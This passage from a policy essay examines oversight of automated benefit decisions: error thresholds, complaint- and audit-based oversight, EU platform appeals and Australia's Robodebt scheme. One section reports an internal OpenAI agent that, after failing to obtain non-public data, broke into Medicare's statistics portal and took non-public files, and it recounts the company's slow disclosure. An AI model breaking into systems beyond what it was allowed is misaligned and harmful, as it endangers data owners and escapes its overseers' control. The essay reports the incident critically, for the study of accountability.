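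The two sides are partly concerned with different stages. Under existing law, people who have been harmed can often find a party to sue, and a court can hold an office responsible without establishing which component failed. Gardhouse and colleagues are more concerned with preventing the next failure. If a court ordered the invented office to repay the claimant, the office would still need to know why the agent had read three months' pay as one month's, and its supplier might be the only company able to find out.

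## Can such a structure answer to the public?

Even if the claimant won her case and the supplier corrected the agent's mistake, the public might still have no say in how readily the benefits office in the example stops people's payments. A system is responsive to the public if its decisions would change with the public's legitimate interests or instructions. Reading last week's decisions can't establish this, because responsiveness, like the tracking condition, depends on what the system would do in other circumstances.

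Suppose parliament decided that back pay should count as income for the months in which people earned it. The system would be responsive to that instruction if the office's wrongful suspensions for back pay stopped within days, but not if they continued until a court intervened, even if most people liked its other decisions.

Instructions and interests can also conflict, as they did when New Zealand's social development ministry followed legislation that required it to suspend payments. A majority might also want the office to cut off an unpopular group that the law entitles to support. Refusing would not make the office unresponsive in this sense, because the demand would not be "legitimate".

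### From voters to the monitor

An instruction from voters passes through several organisations before it affects a payment, and each one has to fill in details the previous one left open. The right-hand column describes the invented office.

| Step | What one passes to the next | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Voters to legislature | A vote for a party | Any view on how many mistaken suspensions to accept |
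| Legislature to agency | A law that sets an income limit | How sure the agency must be before it stops a payment |
| Agency to supplier | A contract that requires 95% of proposals to be correct | Which mistakes do the most harm |
| Supplier to monitor | A rule that flags unusual income | People whose income is always irregular |

Even simple software can fail to carry out a policy as intended. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes benefits systems in Florida, Texas and California that apply rules written by programmers. When these systems failed, it was typically because the rules were coded wrongly or distorted the policy. A correctly coded rule can also have effects that nobody voted for. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months without work might exclude women on maternity leave.

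An office that builds on a company's general-purpose model has less control, and it may rely on the company's general test results instead of testing the model on the office's own work. New York City's chatbot for explaining local rules to businesses wrongly told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips.

Information also has to reach the public, because voters can't object to a system they have never heard of. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies authorised to use automated decision-making. Only 17% disclosed that they used it. For 74%, the public information didn't show whether they did.

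### A threshold as a policy choice

The table's second row leaves open how sure the office must be before it suspends a payment. Let p be the probability that the office is overpaying a claimant, W the harm of a wrongful suspension, and M the harm of missing an overpayment. Suspending the payment has an expected harm of (1 − p) × W, and leaving it alone has an expected harm of p × M. Suspending does less harm when:

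- p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed overpayment, the office should suspend a payment only when the probability of overpayment is at least 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9.

The formula also works in reverse. Setting the threshold at t means counting a wrongful suspension as t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad as a missed overpayment. A threshold of 0.8 implies a ratio of 4, and 0.99 implies 99. Many programs that sort cases into two groups default to 0.5, so anyone who accepts the default has made a policy choice, perhaps without noticing, to count the two mistakes as equally bad.

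In the invented office, only about 35% of the proposed suspensions that reach the caseworker are sound. If she confirmed them all, the office would be acting as if a wrongful suspension did about half as much harm as a missed overpayment. Nobody in the office chose that ratio, and probably few voters would choose it.

Courts have made similar choices in public. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as harmful as freeing a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 0.91. Civil courts usually decide on the balance of probabilities, which is a threshold of 0.5. Lawyers can challenge these standards and legislatures can change them. In the invented office, a manager chooses the threshold as a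 setting in the monitor. Missed overpayments come out of his budget, while claimants bear most of the harm of wrongful suspensions, so he has a reason to set the threshold too low.

The calculation depends on the agent's probabilities being accurate. If the agent is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a threshold of 0.9 applies a ratio of about 2.3 in those cases instead of 9. A single ratio also doesn't account for differences between claimants, since losing a month's benefit does more harm to someone with no savings. The office also has a third option: it can write to the claimant and wait for a reply before stopping payments.

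### Police patrols and fire alarms

A legislature that sets a ratio still has to find out whether the office follows it. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways of supervising an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature inspects a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it creates procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain about the agency and seek a remedy from that agency, a court or the legislature.

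Critics had accused the US Congress of neglecting oversight because it carried out few patrols. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that members had good reason to prefer alarms. Patrols use up time on conduct that may have bothered nobody, and they can miss violations outside the sample. Alarms direct attention to conduct that people object to, and members of Congress can take credit for helping whoever complained. Complainants and the courts also bear much of the cost.

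An alarm works only if somebody affected can recognise the problem and has a reason to report it. People will complain if their payments stop, but they usually won't if the office overpays them, so the invented office can't use complaints to estimate how many overpayments it misses. Some people also complain more readily than others. Suppose the office wrongly suspends 100 people who speak the local language well and 100 who don't. If 40 of the first group complain and 10 of the second, a manager who counts complaints will think the office made four times as many errors in the first group.

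Patrols can correct this if the inspector samples both groups and both kinds of mistake. Australia's national audit office (ANAO) audited an AI model that the health department used from July 2024 to December 2025 to detect possible fraud by health providers. A falsely accused doctor might complain, but a provider whose fraud the model missed would not report it.

An alarm also has to reach someone who can act, which the complaints at the New Zealand ministry failed to do for months.

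### Appeals against content moderation

Online platforms already run cascades with a formal right of appeal, on a far larger scale than any benefits office. Typically, a classifier scores each post, and the platform removes some automatically and sends less certain cases to a human reviewer. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most platforms since February 2024, adds several steps after the decision.

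The platform must give the user its reasons, including whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. If she is still dissatisfied, she can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, at little or no cost. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision, and the user can also go to court.

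According to European Commission figures from early 2026, users had challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since 2024. The platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

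Neither percentage measures the error rate of moderation as a whole. People probably appeal more often when they have a good case, and the outside bodies see mainly disputes that the platform has already refused to settle. Some reversals also don't show that the platform misjudged the post, because Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, found against platforms by default when they did not supply the content. For comparison, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated in January 2025 that one or two in ten of its removals might have been mistakes.

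The difference in volume matters more than the difference in percentages. Although the figures cover different platforms and periods, the outside bodies clearly handle far fewer than one in a thousand of the decisions that users challenge. They can correct individual mistakes, but they see too few cases to keep the platforms' error rates down.

Complaints can reveal mistakes better under the Act than in the invented office. A person who reported a post can also appeal if the platform leaves it up, so complaints can reveal posts wrongly left up as well as posts wrongly removed. The Act also provides for patrols by requiring the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and assess the wider risks of their systems.

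The platforms still choose their own thresholds, within legal limits. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would require much higher confidence before its systems removed content. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the trade-off was that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts. Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%.

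Judging by those figures, the trade-off may have been a good one, but Meta both made the choice and measured the result. A user could appeal the removal of her post but had no similar way to appeal the threshold.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years despite complaints, appeals and inspections. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, it compared the income they reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the figures didn't match and the person supplied no better evidence, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year. Information Age's *govt agencies fall short on automation transparency* quotes the information commissioner as saying that Robodebt "relied heavily" on automated decision-making for this averaging.

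Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year. If she had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, the system would count A$13,000 as undeclared income.

Until 2016, staff investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for payslips. The government then left most of that work to the recipients, who sometimes had to find payslips from years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

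The scheme used no machine learning, and its arithmetic was usually correct. A monitor that checked only the arithmetic would have approved the debts. But the scheme wrongly assumed that people earn the same amount every fortnight, and it had no legal basis for treating an average as proof of a debt.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 left out this advice. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that debts calculated by averaging had no legal basis. The department did not appeal or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no easy way to learn of them. Carney's appointment ended later that year and the government did not renew it.

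In Bovens's terms, the department was an actor that owed an explanation, and for years it gave poor ones to the forums that asked. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the Royal Commission into Robodebt later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice. Officials then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. Appeals had repeatedly given warning of the problem, but the department could settle each one separately and continue to raise debts against everyone else.

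The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, could compel witnesses and documents and reported in July 2023. The Canberra Times' *New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates* reports the commission's finding that the scheme was "neither legal nor fair". Holmes heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

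The government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2020 it agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers paid for all of this. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commissioner announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, but the commissioner could not penalise those who had left.

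Robodebt therefore eventually led to explanation, questioning and consequences, but more than six years passed between Carney's first ruling and Holmes's report. The government was the actor, and until the courts and the Royal Commission became involved, it also controlled most of the information a forum would have needed.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

Services Australia, which ran Robodebt, also runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient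 records.

In November the minister responsible for Services Australia tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Most of the dates below come from those documents, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
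| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
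| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI documented the breach more than halfway through the 97 days before the public heard about it. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in the Australian government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company sent its email.

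OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the company's explanation. Altman declined to appear at the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone. He said staff had chosen the inbox because they considered the breach a technical matter and so contacted technical staff at the agency, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

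Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed under questioning that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. Fire-alarm oversight depends on someone noticing harm, and no patient had suffered a loss she could have noticed. The government's own patrols had not found the breach either. The forum learned of the conduct only because OpenAI chose to report it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that such reports were at their discretion.

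The tabled messages also show officials preparing for questions. A staff member in the minister's office suggested briefing Australia's AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised." That expectation appears to have helped get the information passed on. But the agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. The agency and OpenAI both had a reason to control when the public found out.

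The consequences for OpenAI have so far been bad publicity and the cost of its own repairs. The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked about this.

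OpenAI did change its conduct. Kwon said real-time monitoring now raises an alarm when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this let the company tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on 83 days, but it is one case, reported by the company itself.

On 12 October the parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review and promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the necessary bill is due in 2027.

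Several of the recommendations commit the government to less than the announcement suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which is only to "consider" making it mandatory. Another is to explore an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by models they developed. The public can read the recommendations but not the reviewers' findings, because the government has not published the review itself. Albanese suggested this was for reasons of national security.

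The committee's final report then made 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee wants to stop regulators from penalising a company using information it was required to report. Regulators could still investigate independently. This protection should encourage companies to report early, which is important when a breach might otherwise go undetected. It could also make penalties harder to impose, since the company's own report may be the main evidence.

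Parliament questioned OpenAI only 12 days after the public learned of the breach, although the harm was far smaller than Robodebt's. The politicians were questioning a foreign company that had already admitted the facts, whereas in Robodebt a government would have had to expose its own unlawful scheme.

### Research on AI agents in public offices

Schmitz and colleagues' interviews with six German officials are among the few direct sources on whether public offices can supervise AI agents. Three of the officials worked for federal agencies, two for state agencies and one for a municipal agency. The researchers used a prepared guide but could ask follow-up questions, and they grouped the answers into themes drawn from the interviews.

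The officials said that well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it. Only one mentioned a body with formal authority over AI specifically. Relations between project teams and compliance units were often adversarial, and some officials said teams cut back their plans before showing them to the units. An outsider who inspected the approved projects would not learn what the teams had left out.

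Schmitz and colleagues recommend moving more of the supervision to the departments that use the agents, with some central coordination. In the invented office, caseworkers would help watch the agent as well as decide its cases. They know more about irregular wages than a compliance unit does, but they already have 550 cases a week. The German officials also described workloads so high that staff saw oversight as another burden. Officials who had worked in mixed teams of compliance and project staff reported more success, though six interviews can't show whether the teams caused it.

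Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 of the most-cited papers on AI in public administration and digital government from 2019 to 2025. None studied AI agents. Nineteen studied systems that even experts can't inspect, such as neural networks trained for one task, and 11 studied general-purpose models. Fifty did not describe their system well enough to classify it.

The reviewers chose papers by citation count, which disadvantages recent work, so they may have missed newer studies of agents. The interview study itself shows that some such work exists. Schmitz and Rystrøm also had leading roles in both papers, so the two are not independent accounts of the same gap.

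The gap matters because earlier findings may not apply to agents. An official using a chatbot can read each answer before acting on it, but an agent may take many steps before anyone looks. A study of how officials check single answers is therefore weak evidence of how well they would supervise an agent. Robodebt is a useful warning about law and politics, but unlike an agent, it applied a fixed rule the same way every time.

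### Public input and political pressure

The best argument for public input is that no expert can calculate how much worse a wrongful suspension is than a missed overpayment. A statistician can estimate how many of each error a given threshold will produce, but deciding how many to accept means dividing harm between claimants and taxpayers, which is an ordinary political decision. Claimants also know things that designers miss, such as how often employers pay wages late.

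Some evidence suggests that members of the public can handle such choices. In 2019 researchers convened two citizens' juries in England to discuss AI systems that were accurate but hard to explain. After hearing from experts over several days, the jurors generally preferred accuracy in medical cases but gave more weight to explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. Two juries can't represent a country, and they were not choosing between kinds of error. But their answers varied sensibly with the use, and an office that applied a single default threshold could not make those distinctions.

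The best argument for independence is that political pressure often falls on people with little power to resist it. Most voters don't receive the benefits, so a minister can gain support by being tough on overpayments while a minority is harmed by the mistakes. Robodebt was expected to save a lot of money and suited a political campaign against welfare cheating. A tribunal member who had nothing to gain from the savings or the campaign identified the legal fault, but officials who wanted to please ministers ignored the finding or kept it from them. If elected politicians could adjust a threshold whenever a newspaper ran a story about fraud, claimants with identical files might get different decisions in different weeks.

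Supporters of public input can answer that the public was badly informed about Robodebt. Voters never got to consider the department's legal advice or the number of false debts, and might have objected if they had. That is plausible, but it means public input depends on someone independent measuring and publishing the errors.

The two arguments apply mostly to different tasks. In the invented office, parliament could set the nine-to-one ratio in law, after hearing from claimants, and change it only by a public vote. Courts would still protect claimants from a ratio or a rule that violated their rights. Neither ministers nor the office's managers could change the threshold for a particular case or week. The national audit office, which is independent of the office's managers, would test how the system behaves.

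This division is imperfect because whoever measures the errors must also decide what counts as one. An auditor who counted only suspensions that broke the written rules would have found nothing wrong in New Zealand. The audit office should therefore publish its definition of an error and let claimants challenge it. If it found that only 70% of the payments suspended just above the threshold were overpayments, it could report that the office suspending them was applying a ratio of about two to one, when parliament had chosen nine to one.
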